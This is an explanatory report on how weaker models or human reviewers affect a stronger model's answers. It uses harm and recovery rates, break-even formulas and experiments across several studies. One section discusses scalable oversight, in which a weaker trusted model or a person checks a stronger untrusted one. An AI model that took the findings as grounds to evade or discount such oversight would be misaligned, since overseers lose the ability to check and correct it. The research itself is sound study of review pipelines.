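# When weaker rewriters damage correct answers from stronger models

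## What it means for a weaker editor to revise a stronger author

Another model or a person often revises a language model's draft answer before anyone uses it. The revision can do harm when the reviser is less able than the drafter. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) tested this in *Revision or Re-Solving?* with 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash answer each question, then told OpenAI's older and much weaker GPT-4o-mini to check the answer and give its own best one. The number of right answers fell from 178 to 114.

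The prompt contained instructions to identify errors in the reasoning or the chosen letter and then supply an answer. It had no instruction to keep an answer that was already right, and it did not identify the model that had written the draft. GPT-4o-mini gets about a third of these questions right by itself, so it must have relied heavily on the drafts to get 114 right, but it still replaced at least 64 right answers with wrong ones.

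### Author, editor and "weaker"

The author is the model or person who writes an answer, and the editor is the one who revises it. The editor's version replaces the original. A weaker editor is one who scores lower than the author when each does the same task alone.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) paired up 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and defined the stronger member of each pair as the one that scored higher when answering the questions unaided, regardless of size or release date. The gap between the two scores ranged from half a point to almost 40 points, so a "weaker" model could be nearly as good as its partner or far worse. In all 48 pairs, the weaker model solved some questions that the stronger one got wrong, on average 7.5% of all questions. Without these questions, a weaker editor would have nothing of its own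 to contribute.

Weakness also depends on the task. An editor may be worse than the author at physics but better at writing gently or following a house rule. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to rewrite the answers of larger ones. One corrector, with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), rewrote answers from GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. The rewritten answers scored 26% higher on empathy and between 28% and 30% higher on harmlessness, but 0.5% lower on truthfulness, a drop small enough to be noise.

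The same pattern is clearer in programming. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B solves 8.9% of the problems in the Aider code-editing benchmark within two attempts, while the far larger DeepSeek-R1 solves 67.6%. In *Cascaded Code Editing*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model for the narrower job of merging DeepSeek-R1's short sketch of a change into the full file. Together the two models beat DeepSeek-R1's own score by 11.1%. The training mattered, since an untrained 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, given a correct sketch, made the requested changes but dropped or garbled two functions that the sketch had left unchanged.

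An editor, in this report, revises the text of an answer without changing the model that wrote it. This is easy to confuse with model editing, which changes a network's weights so that it gives a different answer from then on. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes the aim of model editing as updating particular items of knowledge while leaving other behaviour unchanged. The methods in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) do this by altering specific layers that store factual associations. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model became 6.6 points more accurate on unseen problems after adjusting its own parameters.

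### Four outcomes of an edit

If a grader can mark answers right or wrong, an edit can leave a correct answer correct, make it wrong, correct a wrong answer, or leave it wrong. The harm rate is the share of initially correct answers that are wrong after editing. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that are correct after editing. Because the two rates have different denominators, subtracting one from the other generally doesn't give the net change in accuracy.

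A different Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted all four outcomes for models revising their own answers. The table compares two of these runs, one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and one on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, kept | 186 | 2,762 |
| Correct, spoiled | 44 | 159 |
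| Wrong, repaired | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, left | 708 | 227 |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models repaired 35% of their errors. The smaller model spoiled correct answers at more than three times the larger model's rate, but it still fixed far more answers than it spoiled because only 230 of its 1,319 original answers were correct. The larger model started with 89% correct, so even with a modest harm rate it spoiled more answers than it repaired, and a strong author is nearly always in that position.

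Some of the measured harm depends on how a study scores unreadable revisions. Zhang marks them wrong, while Zhang and Shrestha fall back on the author's answer, so an editor's formatting errors don't count toward the harm rate.

Right and wrong are also coarse categories for longer work, because a single revision of a ten-page report can repair one claim and spoil another. A merged code file can contain the requested change and an unwanted deletion elsewhere. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, treat changes outside the requested region as a separate type of error. When training a small model to merge code, they penalized each stray line more heavily (0.35) than each faulty line inside the region (0.25).

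### Where such editing happens

In self-correction, one model is both author and editor. It receives the question, its own earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider, but no new evidence. This is the limiting case of a weaker editor, and it is a useful baseline because there is no gap in ability, so any harm must come from revising.

In the usual form of cross-model review, a different model reads the question and the author's full response, then returns the final answer. Zhang and Shrestha told their reviewers to keep a correct solution and fix an incorrect one, a more cautious instruction than the one GPT-4o-mini received. Commercial products use similar methods. In Researcher, the report-writing agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a GPT model writes the draft and Claude reviews it before delivery, according to Microsoft. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, gauravanand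 (2026) promises a review "without turning the reviewer into a second author". But the reviewer generates the final version, so it largely determines how much of the draft survives. It isn't obvious whether the GPT model or Claude is weaker, and the answer may change with the next release.

Some systems use a small corrector as a permanent step to revise a larger model's answers. Ji and colleagues built one that receives only the user's question and the large model's answer. It learned which parts to copy and which to correct from pairs of original and improved answers. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier system whose separately trained corrector kept working when researchers switched it to correcting a larger generator's output.

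Other correctors work from documents. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a cloud service that compares a draft with source material and rewrites whatever conflicts with it. If a medical summary names the patient as Kevin and the record says Jane, the service changes the name to Jane. Such an editor needs no medical knowledge, but it inherits any errors in its sources. One example in the documentation changes an interest rate from 5% to 4.5% based on a note dated July 2024. If the rate had risen to 5% since then, the service would have made a correct answer wrong.

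A critic has less direct power than an editor. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which a critic model gives feedback, as a score or in words, and a "refine model" uses it to rewrite the answer. The refine model may be the author itself. GitHub's coding assistant has a critic called the rubber duck, which runs on a different model from the one doing the work. GitHub (2026) reports that a Claude critic has been available since May 2026 for sessions that run on GPT. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic can read the code but cannot change any file, and the main agent decides what to do with the comments. Such a critic is not strictly an editor, but it can still cause the same damage indirectly, if it reports an error in correct content (a false alarm) and the author changes that content in response.

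In the last arrangement, the final editor is a human expert. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text without giving them medical advice, then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the transcript, edits the note where necessary, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In 60 simulated scenarios, g-AMIE took histories and proposed diagnoses and plans better than clinicians working under the same restrictions. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the design probably understates what clinicians can do. Even so, the reviewing physician may well be weaker than g-AMIE at these specific tasks.

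A weaker editor does not necessarily make a stronger author's work worse. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had non-expert annotators and five language models revise one another's first answers. One task was to guess a film review's star rating from its text. The average annotator's first guesses were worse than any of the models', but people who revised the models' guesses did no net harm. The models mostly made things worse when they revised one another. People changed fewer answers than the models did, and a larger share of their changes were improvements. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, but two later GPT-5 models also failed to gain from revision. An editor's effect on a good draft therefore depends on its restraint as well as its solo score.

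### Why the weaker party goes last

The plainest reasons to have a weaker model edit a stronger model's work are price and speed. A software update typically changes about 15% of the source code, according to Wang and colleagues, so a large model that returns the whole file mostly copies existing code. In the aiXcoder programming tool, Jiang and colleagues gave the copying to a model with 4 billion parameters, and the average wait for a merged file fell from 50 seconds to 1.89 seconds. The small model was no weaker than the large model GLM-5 on this task. In a manual check of 100 real tasks, 91 of the small model's files were acceptable, compared with 88 of GLM-5's.

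That saving came from the small model doing work that the large one would otherwise have done. Adding a reviewer after the answer is complete saves nothing. Zhang and Shrestha estimate that having a weaker model review a stronger one took 2.6 times as much computation as asking the stronger model alone, and the answers were 1.6 points less accurate on average.

Some developers add a corrector because they cannot change the author. A company that rents a model over the internet has no access to the model's weights, and the company's rules on tone or safety may change faster than anyone could retrain a large model. Only the small corrector has to be trained, and it can then revise the output of any number of authors. Ji and colleagues used theirs with 11 different models.

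Trust is a separate motive. GitHub says it chose a critic from another model family because such a critic is less likely to share the author's blind spots. This argument depends on the critic being different rather than stronger, and it seems sound within limits. A critic that fails on different questions from the author can be useful even if it fails on more questions overall, provided that someone can tell its good objections from its bad ones.

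In medicine, the law is part of the reason a human reviews the software's work, even when the software is stronger. Diagnosis and treatment are regulated activities, and Vedadi and colleagues stress that a licensed professional must remain responsible for them at all times. A higher test score does not transfer that responsibility to the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds a similar problem wherever AI agents act on a person's behalf, because they do more, and do it faster, than the legally responsible human can supervise. It also discusses an observation by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price that it is somewhat circular to rely on humans to monitor systems meant to improve on human performance.

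AI safety researchers call the general form of this problem scalable oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as the supervision of systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adopts this definition and notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. In some safety proposals, a weaker model that developers trust checks or rewrites the output of a stronger model that they do not trust. These proposals accept some loss of quality as a tradeoff.

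In much of the work on scalable oversight, however, the overseer judges an answer rather than rewriting it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for instance, treats the human as a verifier and allows for two kinds of failure, in which the check lets a false claim through or the human carries out the check incorrectly. A verifier who fails may accept a bad answer or reject a good one, but an editor can also introduce a mistake that the author never made.

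## When editing helps or hurts on balance

An editor that repairs some answers and spoils others can raise or lower the batch's overall accuracy. The outcome depends on the harm rate h, the recovery rate r and the author's accuracy before editing, a.

### The break-even point

Suppose the author gets a share a of the answers right. The editor spoils a share h of these, so a(1 − h) of all answers stay correct. The author gets the other 1 − a wrong, and the editor repairs a share r of them. Adding the two groups gives

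accuracy after editing = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting the original accuracy leaves

net change = (1 − a)r − ah

Editing breaks even when the repairs, (1 − a)r, equal the losses, ah. Collecting the terms in a gives r = a(r + h), so

break-even accuracy = r / (r + h)

An author below this accuracy gains from having every answer edited, and an author above it loses.

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its own answers to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, Zhang measured a harm rate of 5.4% and a recovery rate of 35.0%. Those rates put break-even at an initial accuracy of about 86.5%. The model started above that, at 89.3%, and revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.1). The loss is probably not due to chance, but it could be very small.

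Olmo-3.1-32B, a smaller open-weight model, gained 1.7 points from editing on the same questions, a better result than Llama's. It repaired a much smaller share of its wrong answers than Llama did (96 of 463, or 20.7%), but it spoiled only 40 of its 2,807 correct ones (1.4%). Its break-even accuracy was therefore 93.6%, well above its starting accuracy of 85.8%.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate r to the harm rate h, so halving h raises it as much as doubling r. Editing helps only if r is more than a/(1 − a) times h. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this multiplier climbs steeply, from 3 for an author that is right 75% of the time to 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, an editor that spoils more than one in 19 correct answers (5.3%) lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error. Llama's harm rate was slightly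 above 5.3%.

These figures also depend on the kind of question. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the editor changes. With four options, an editor can replace one wrong answer with another. Tao and colleagues note that a model that drops its wrong choice and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. On open-ended questions, a blind guess would almost never be right. An editor that is equally good at spotting errors should therefore have a lower break-even on open-ended questions than on BoolQ.

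In a batch that has already been edited and graded, the editor helped if it repaired more answers than it spoiled, and the break-even formula adds nothing to those counts. The formula is useful when a developer has measured r and h on one sample and wants to predict how the same editor will affect another batch or another author's answers.

Reitich tested the first kind of prediction on computer-generated arithmetic problems, in three batches of 500. One model answered each problem alone, then answered it again after reading a worked solution. Reitich used rates from two batches to predict final accuracy in the third at each level of difficulty. The predictions were off by an average of about 1 percentage point when the same model wrote the worked solution and 3 to 5 points when a different model did. When Llama 3.2 read solutions by the weaker Mistral, the predictions correctly showed a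 loss of accuracy at every level. Llama's accuracy was 84.9% on its own and 64.9% after it read Mistral's solutions.

Predicting what happens with a different author is riskier. On one of these batches, Llama repaired 32 of 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of 419 right ones when given Mistral's solutions, for a break-even of 59%. When the two models swapped roles, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of 173 right ones, for a break-even of 93%. The models were answering with advice rather than editing a draft, but the lesson also applies to editing. Both rates are specific to a particular pairing, instruction and set of tasks, and a developer who changes any of these should measure them again.

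### Repeated editing

Some systems edit an answer several times. If h and r stay the same, the net-change formula applies to every round, and each round changes the accuracy from a to r + (1 − r − h)a. The gap between the accuracy and r/(r + h) is therefore multiplied by 1 − r − h each round, which is about 0.6 with Llama's rates. The table applies the rates from the two BoolQ runs to hypothetical authors.

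| Round | Llama's rates, author at 95% | Llama's rates, author at 60% | Olmo's rates, author at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 91.6% | 70.7% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 77.1% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 80.9% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 84.5% | 94.0% |
| Limit | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.6% |

Repeated editing thus moves every author's accuracy toward the break-even level, and after enough rounds the author's skill has no effect on the result. Even Olmo's careful editing would slowly lower the accuracy of an author who started at 95%.

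In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit for models that revise their own answers and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the rates in a single round of revision, predicted accuracy over five rounds, and found that the actual accuracy closely followed the predictions. In a separate test, they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, for instance by planting correct or incorrect first answers in the right proportions, and accuracy converged on the same value every time.

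The paper calls this value an upper bound, which holds for models that start below it. But the runs that began at 100% could not improve. These runs are the closest match to a weak editor revising an excellent author's work, because the correct answers did not come from the model's own first attempt.

Other researchers have arrived at the same mathematics. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) gives the same factor for the speed of convergence. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to individual questions and sorts them by whether further rounds help, hurt or make no difference. It adds a margin for modelling error because real revisions don't follow the two-rate model exactly.

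Accuracy can exceed the limit only if the harm rate is zero, in which case any recovery rate above zero eventually brings it to 100%. Yang and colleagues simulated this by stopping revision as soon as an answer was correct, and accuracy rose past the old limit. Real editors can't always tell when an answer is correct. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models checking their own work could not reliably recognise correct answers and, over several rounds, broke more answers than they fixed.

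### When the rates change

The design of Yang and colleagues' experiment favoured constant rates because the model saw only the question and the latest answer in each round. Llama3-8B's two rates stayed nearly the same from round to round. The rates would probably be less stable in other settings, for several reasons.

The recovery rate can fall from one round of editing to the next, partly because some errors are easier to repair than others. Suppose an editor is given 100 wrong answers. It has a 70% chance of repairing each of 50 answers in any round, and it can never repair the other 50. The first round repairs 35 answers, a recovery rate of 35%. That leaves 15 repairable errors among 65, so the second round repairs about 10, a rate of only 16%. The harm rate can fall in the same way once the editor has overturned the correct answers that were easiest to overturn.

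Experiments with several rounds are consistent with this but don't prove it. Tao and colleagues ran up to five rounds of revision and found that almost all the new information came in the first. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) describes models repairing faulty code over five passes. Most of the successful repairs came in the first two, and a large group of programs was still broken at the end. Gains that shrink over later rounds are weak evidence by themselves, because constant rates also produce them. The large group of unrepaired programs is stronger evidence, because a recovery rate that stayed high would have kept reducing it.

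The mix of tasks can also change. Reitich compared predictions from one overall pair of rates with predictions from separate rates for each difficulty level. On a batch with the original mix, both predictions were off by about 0.8 points. On batches with a single difficulty level, predictions from the overall rates were off by 7.1 points on average, and those from the separate rates by 3.8. A developer who measures an editor on a typical week's questions may therefore predict its effect poorly in an unusually hard week.

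Giving a rewriter extra material can be enough to make it break more correct answers. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own Python programs, all of which had passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When it also received Mistral's attempt at the same task, it broke 100. The programs, instruction and tests were the same in both runs.

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) asked GPT-4 to reconsider its answers to 440 reasoning tasks over several rounds. With a plain request to reconsider, 14.5% of the answers changed and then changed back. The two-rate model allows for such reversals but treats each change as independent of earlier ones. If the same few fragile answers keep flipping, the average rates don't show that a large group of answers will stay the same however many times they are edited.

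The formula also assumes that the edited answer replaces the original. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) instead drew eight solutions to each mathematics problem from a model, had the model criticise and rewrite each one four times, and took the most common final answer. A spoiled solution then matters only if it changes the result of the vote, so editing could in principle make the average solution worse without making the final answer worse. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% this way, against 29.4% for a vote among eight unedited solutions. But more rounds did not reliably help. On a smaller test, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% after two rounds and 40.0% after five.

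### Why the same editor does more damage as authors improve

Suppose a company keeps its editor and replaces the author with a better one. If h and r stay at Llama's BoolQ values, editing raises accuracy by 2.6 points when the author is 80% accurate. It lowers accuracy by 1.4 points when the author is 90% accurate, 3.4 points at 95% and 5.0 points at 99%, because the editor receives more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

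Each extra point of author accuracy lowers the net value of editing by r + h, or 0.4 points in this example. The edited answers still improve when the author does, but only by 60% as much. If a company replaced a 90% accurate author with a 95% accurate one, its edited accuracy would rise from 88.6% to 91.6%. If it also dropped the editor, its accuracy would be 95%.

A stronger author's remaining errors may also be harder to repair. Li (2025) suggests in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, though this hypothesis rests on comparisons between models revising their own work. If a better author halved the recovery rate in the Llama example and left the harm rate unchanged, break-even would drop from 86.5% to 76.3%. The better author would then be further above break-even, both because its accuracy is higher and because break-even is lower.

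An editor's blind spots could produce the same effect even if no error is deep. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models a system that improves by learning from the errors that a fixed checker catches. Each round removes a constant share of the errors that the checker can detect, but errors in its blind spot decrease only as far as the learning carries over to them. As the system improves, the checker can't detect a growing share of the errors that remain. The paper says its least realistic assumption is that the blind spot never changes, and a better author might well make new kinds of errors that the old editor can catch.

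The harm rate h could fall as the author improves, because a better author may explain correct answers more clearly and a sensible editor would then overturn fewer of them. If h fell fast enough, the break-even accuracy would rise along with the author's accuracy, and editing would still help on balance. The arithmetic allows this, so the claim that editing becomes more harmful applies to editors whose rates hold roughly steady, or whose recovery rate falls faster than their harm rate.

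Editing is also not necessarily safe where the author is weak. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems and a Qwen 2.5 model chose between them. The first answers were least accurate on the longest problems, those with six sentences or more, where only 53.7% were right. This was also the only group in which Qwen's choices lowered accuracy, because it corrected few of the wrong answers (4.0%) and replaced more of the right ones with wrong ones (7.5%). The evidence is a hint at most, since the group had only 134 problems, the net loss was three, and Reitich chose to group by sentence count after trying six features. Still, it is plausible that a problem too hard for the author may also confuse the editor.

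### When a spoiled answer costs more than a missed error

So far, one repaired error has made up for one spoiled answer. Often it doesn't. The cost weight λ is the number of repaired errors needed to make up for one spoiled answer, and it multiplies the loss in the net-change formula:

net value = (1 − a)r − λah

Setting this to zero gives a new break-even accuracy, r/(r + λh). The table shows how quickly it moves for the two BoolQ editors.

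| Cost weight λ | Break-even, Llama-3.1-70B | Break-even, Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| 1 | 86.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 59.3% |

At λ = 5, Llama's revisions would help on balance only for an author who was wrong almost half the time. Olmo's revisions raised its accuracy, but they would also do more harm than good at this λ, since it started at 85.8%. Revisions help on balance only if λ is below the ratio of repairs to spoiled answers. That ratio is 2.4 for Olmo (96 repairs and 40 spoiled answers) and about 0.8 for Llama (122 repairs and 159 spoiled answers).

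Zhang's version of this calculation has a third term for computation, which lowers break-even further. If the computation for 100 edits is weighted the same as one repaired error, Llama's break-even at λ = 1 falls from 86.5% to 84.1%. Zhang's experiments use λ = 1 and give computation no weight.

Applying a different weight requires separate counts of repaired and spoiled answers, but many studies publish only the accuracy before and after editing. Reitich illustrates the problem with results that Jie Huang and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right, then 183 after revising its answers. It could have spoiled 8 answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 of its errors. The two cases are equivalent at λ = 1, but at λ = 5 the first is a loss equal to 40 repaired errors and the second a loss equal to 76.

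There is a reasonable case for λ = 1, because a reader who needs the right answer is equally badly off whether the stronger model or the rewriter made the mistake. Equal weights are correct for an exam, where only the final answer counts. The case for a higher weight depends on effects other than whether the final answer is correct.

When an editor spoils a correct answer, the system often discards the correct version, whereas a missed error leaves the answer no worse than before. Wu and colleagues list the inability to return to an earlier, better version among the main weaknesses of existing self-correction methods. Their own system keeps old versions and returns to one when its error detector rates the new version as clearly worse. Without this feature, the system's final accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Keeping the original makes a wrong edit less harmful, but only if a person or a detector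 catches the mistake.

Usually nobody compares the original answer with the revised one. Zhang points out that the risk of damaging a correct answer matters most when a system revises answers automatically and no user makes this comparison. The reader sees one fluent answer with no sign that it replaced a different one. Disagreements between the model that wrote the answer and the model that edited it show which answers deserve a second look, but silent replacement hides them.

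Readers may also trust an edited answer because of their experience with the author alone. Someone who has used a strong author for months has a fair idea of how often it is wrong. That estimate already covers the errors that an editor misses, but not the ones it adds. The added errors may appear in easy answers that the author would almost never get wrong, which an experienced reader has learned not to check. A reader who finds such an error is likely to blame the author, and the developer may try to fix the author instead of the editor.

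None of this determines the value of λ. A developer can estimate it by asking how many errors would have to be fixed for a user to accept one correct answer being made wrong. That number will be different for a trivia game than for a tax return.

In some work, the weight λ should be below 1. If a company uses an editor to check recipes for allergens, missing peanut oil in a recipe labelled nut-free could kill someone, while a needless nut warning may just lead a cook to pick another dish. The company should therefore accept many needless warnings to catch one dangerous error. With λ at 0.2, even Llama's rates would justify editing for any author whose accuracy is below 97.0%.

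That argument covers only edits that are too cautious. The same editor might swap a safe ingredient for one that contains nuts, which is as dangerous as the mistake it was meant to catch. A single λ for all recipes would average the two kinds of mistake. Giving each kind of error its own weight is safer, because we can then compare the total weight of the errors the editor removes with the total weight of those it adds.

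## Weaker models reviewing stronger models' answers

Few experiments directly test what happens when a weaker model, with no special training, revises a stronger model's finished answers to mathematics or science questions. Two useful ones appeared in 2026, and several others test something similar. Ning and colleagues tested only two pairs of models, but they also measured how well each editing model answered without seeing the draft, which gives some idea of where the damage comes from.

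### Separating the draft from the editor

Ning and colleagues put every question through four conditions:

- Author alone: the author answers the question.
- Real draft: the editor reviews the author's answer and gives a final one.
- Editor alone: the editor answers the question with the same prompt the author had, and sees no draft.
- Empty draft: the editor gets the review prompt, but with a meaningless draft in place of the author's answer.

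For a multiple-choice question, the empty draft follows the usual format of two reasons and a letter, but the reasons are filler and a formula picks the letter arbitrarily. For a programming problem, the empty draft is a valid Python stub that does nothing.

The change in accuracy caused by review then splits into three parts:

real draft − author alone = (editor alone − author alone) + (empty draft − editor alone) + (real draft − empty draft)

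The first bracket is the re-solving effect, the change that would follow if the editor's own answers replaced the author's. The second is the scaffold effect, which is what the review instructions and the shape of a draft contribute when the draft has no real content. The third is the content effect, the value of what the author wrote. The three add up to the total whatever the editor does internally, so the split alone can't prove that an editor re-solves anything.

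The paper is mainly about strong editors improving weak drafts, but it also reports the reverse. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the GPQA Diamond science questions, accuracy fell by 32.3 points. GPT-4o-mini is so much worse at these questions that replacing Gemini's answers with its own would have lowered accuracy by 55.6 points (the re-solving effect). The scaffold effect lowered it by another 3.5 points. Reading Gemini's drafts raised it by 26.8 points (the content effect), which made up for a little under half of the re-solving loss.

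Ning and colleagues conclude that strong drafts help weak reviewers. The reviewer scored 57.6% when given Gemini's drafts, compared with 30.8% when given empty ones. But Gemini's own answers scored 89.9%, so for a developer who already had them, adding the reviewer would have lowered the score.

### How many correct answers the editors spoiled

The table gives the role-reversed results for GPQA and for 451 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test that covers many academic subjects.

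| Test | Author | Editor | Author alone | After review | Editor alone | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 57.6% | 34.3% | at least 64 of 178 |
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 77.3% | 72.2% | 62.6% | at least 10 of 153 |
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 22.0% | 11.1% | at least 89 of 188 |
| HLE | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.0% | 16.4% | 14.2% | at least 7 of 81 |

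The last column gives the net fall in correct answers. The number of correct answers the editor spoiled is higher by one for every wrong answer it repaired. Gemini had only 20 wrong answers on GPQA, so GPT-4o-mini spoiled between 64 and 84 correct ones, a harm rate between 36% and 47%. The rate is probably near the lower end, since GPT-4o-mini solved only two of those 20 questions when it answered alone.

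The evidence against Flash Lite is much weaker. Ning and colleagues report significance tests for the three effects but not for the overall falls, and a fall of seven answers out of 451 is well within ordinary variation. When Flash Lite answered the HLE questions alone in two runs, it got 57 right in one and 64 in the other, which is also a difference of seven.

The prompt may have made the damage worse. Its instruction to "Identify any errors" suggests that there are errors to find, and the prompt limits the editor's reply to two short reasons and a letter. GPT-4o-mini has no separate reasoning stage before it answers, so it had to accept or overturn Gemini's answers to graduate-level physics problems without room to work through them. Ning and colleagues didn't test the same models with a prompt that was more cautious or allowed longer replies, so the size of this effect is unknown.

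### Re-solving and deference

In all four rows of the table, accuracy after review lies between the editor's own accuracy and the author's. We would expect this if the editor defers to the draft on some questions and re-solves the rest at its own level. If it defers on a share d of the questions, chosen without regard to whether the draft is right, then

accuracy after review = d × author alone + (1 − d) × editor alone

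The results imply that GPT-4o-mini deferred on about 42% of the GPQA questions and 36% of the HLE questions, and that Flash Lite deferred on 66% and 59%.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered better after reading solutions by the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 70%. On easier school problems, it rose from 88% to 96%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 98%. Both results imply that Llama deferred to DeepSeek-R1 on nearly 80% of the questions.

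In their study of how models reach agreement, Ruan and colleagues assume that a model that reads several solutions will do at least as well as the best of them, and they treat these results as support. Llama did improve after reading the solutions, but replacing DeepSeek-R1's AIME answers with Llama's would have lowered the score by more than 15 points. On a third test, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Llama scored 79% after reading solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which had scored only 62%. That score is suspiciously low for DeepSeek-R1, and a fault in the formatting or grading of its answers seems more likely than a real improvement by Llama.

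Averages like these fit re-solving, but they also fit other explanations. Question-by-question counts are better evidence, and Ning and colleagues published them for the stronger editors, which also spoiled correct answers. GPT-5-mini spoiled 16 of Flash Lite's 122 correct answers on GPQA and 37 of 57 on HLE. Gemini 3 Flash spoiled 3 of GPT-4o-mini's 66 correct answers on GPQA and 22 of 51 on HLE. Accuracy still rose every time because the editors corrected more wrong answers than they spoiled correct ones.

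Even the stronger editors mostly spoiled correct drafts on questions that they got wrong when they answered alone. Across both pairs and both tests, they spoiled 66 of 89 such drafts, but only 12 of the 207 correct drafts on questions that they also got right alone.

A weak editor more often reviews correct answers to questions it would get wrong on its own. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini missed 112 of the 178 GPQA questions that Gemini answered correctly, whereas GPT-5-mini missed only 16 of the 122 that Flash Lite answered correctly. This is probably the main reason weaker editors do more damage to good drafts, and it would apply even if they were no more careless than strong editors.

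It also means that a small net change can hide a lot of damage. On HLE, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 64 questions that Flash Lite missed, and Flash Lite correctly answered 47 that GPT-5-mini missed. If Flash Lite deferred on 59% of the questions, it would have made about 26 of GPT-5-mini's 81 correct answers wrong and corrected about 19 wrong ones, for a net loss of only about seven. These are rough estimates from the deference formula, since the paper gives no question-level counts for weaker editors.

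Tao and colleagues reached a similar explanation using different tasks. In their experiments, models that revised an answer moved it toward what they would have written themselves. This helped when the model that wrote the original answer was weaker than the reviser, and did harm when it was as good or better. On one task, MalAlgoQA, only the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, was good at improving a range of other models' answers.

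### A wider test with 48 pairs

Zhang and Shrestha ran the largest direct test, with 2,500 mathematics questions, 2,500 knowledge questions, 901 reasoning questions and 832 programming tasks. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one's answers, accuracy fell significantly in 22 of the 48 pairs and rose significantly in 8. The other 18 showed no clear change.

The paper lists the average share of questions with each combination of outcomes, and the harm and recovery rates below follow from those shares. Each subject has 12 pairs.

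| Subject | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change in accuracy | Pairs significantly worse | Pairs significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7% | 4.4% | −1.3 points | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 6.4% | 10.4% | +0.1 points | 4 | 5 |
| Reasoning | 6.5% | 11.1% | −1.1 points | 4 | 0 |
| Code | 16.0% | 4.2% | −4.0 points | 8 | 0 |

These harm rates are far below the 36% or more that GPT-4o-mini reached on GPQA. The main difference is that Zhang and Shrestha's editors deferred much more. The final answer was right on 85% of the questions that only the author could answer alone, but on just 17% of those that only the editor could. When the final answer to one of the editor's questions was wrong, it was usually the author's wrong answer.

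On one mathematics test, Ministral-8B deferred strongly to the stronger Qwen3-8B. Answering alone, Ministral was right on 22 questions that Qwen got wrong. It kept all 22 correct answers when it reviewed its own solutions, but it got all 22 questions wrong when it reviewed Qwen's solutions, giving Qwen's answer on 20 of them.

The 85% and 17% also suggest that the weaker editors could barely tell whose answer was better. When only the author was right, the editors lost the correct answer 15% of the time, and when only the editor was right, they gave their own correct answer 17% of the time. Because these rates are so similar, the result depends on how many questions of each kind there are. Only the author was right on about 18% of all questions, and only the editor on about 7.5%, so the editors lost more correct answers than they gained.

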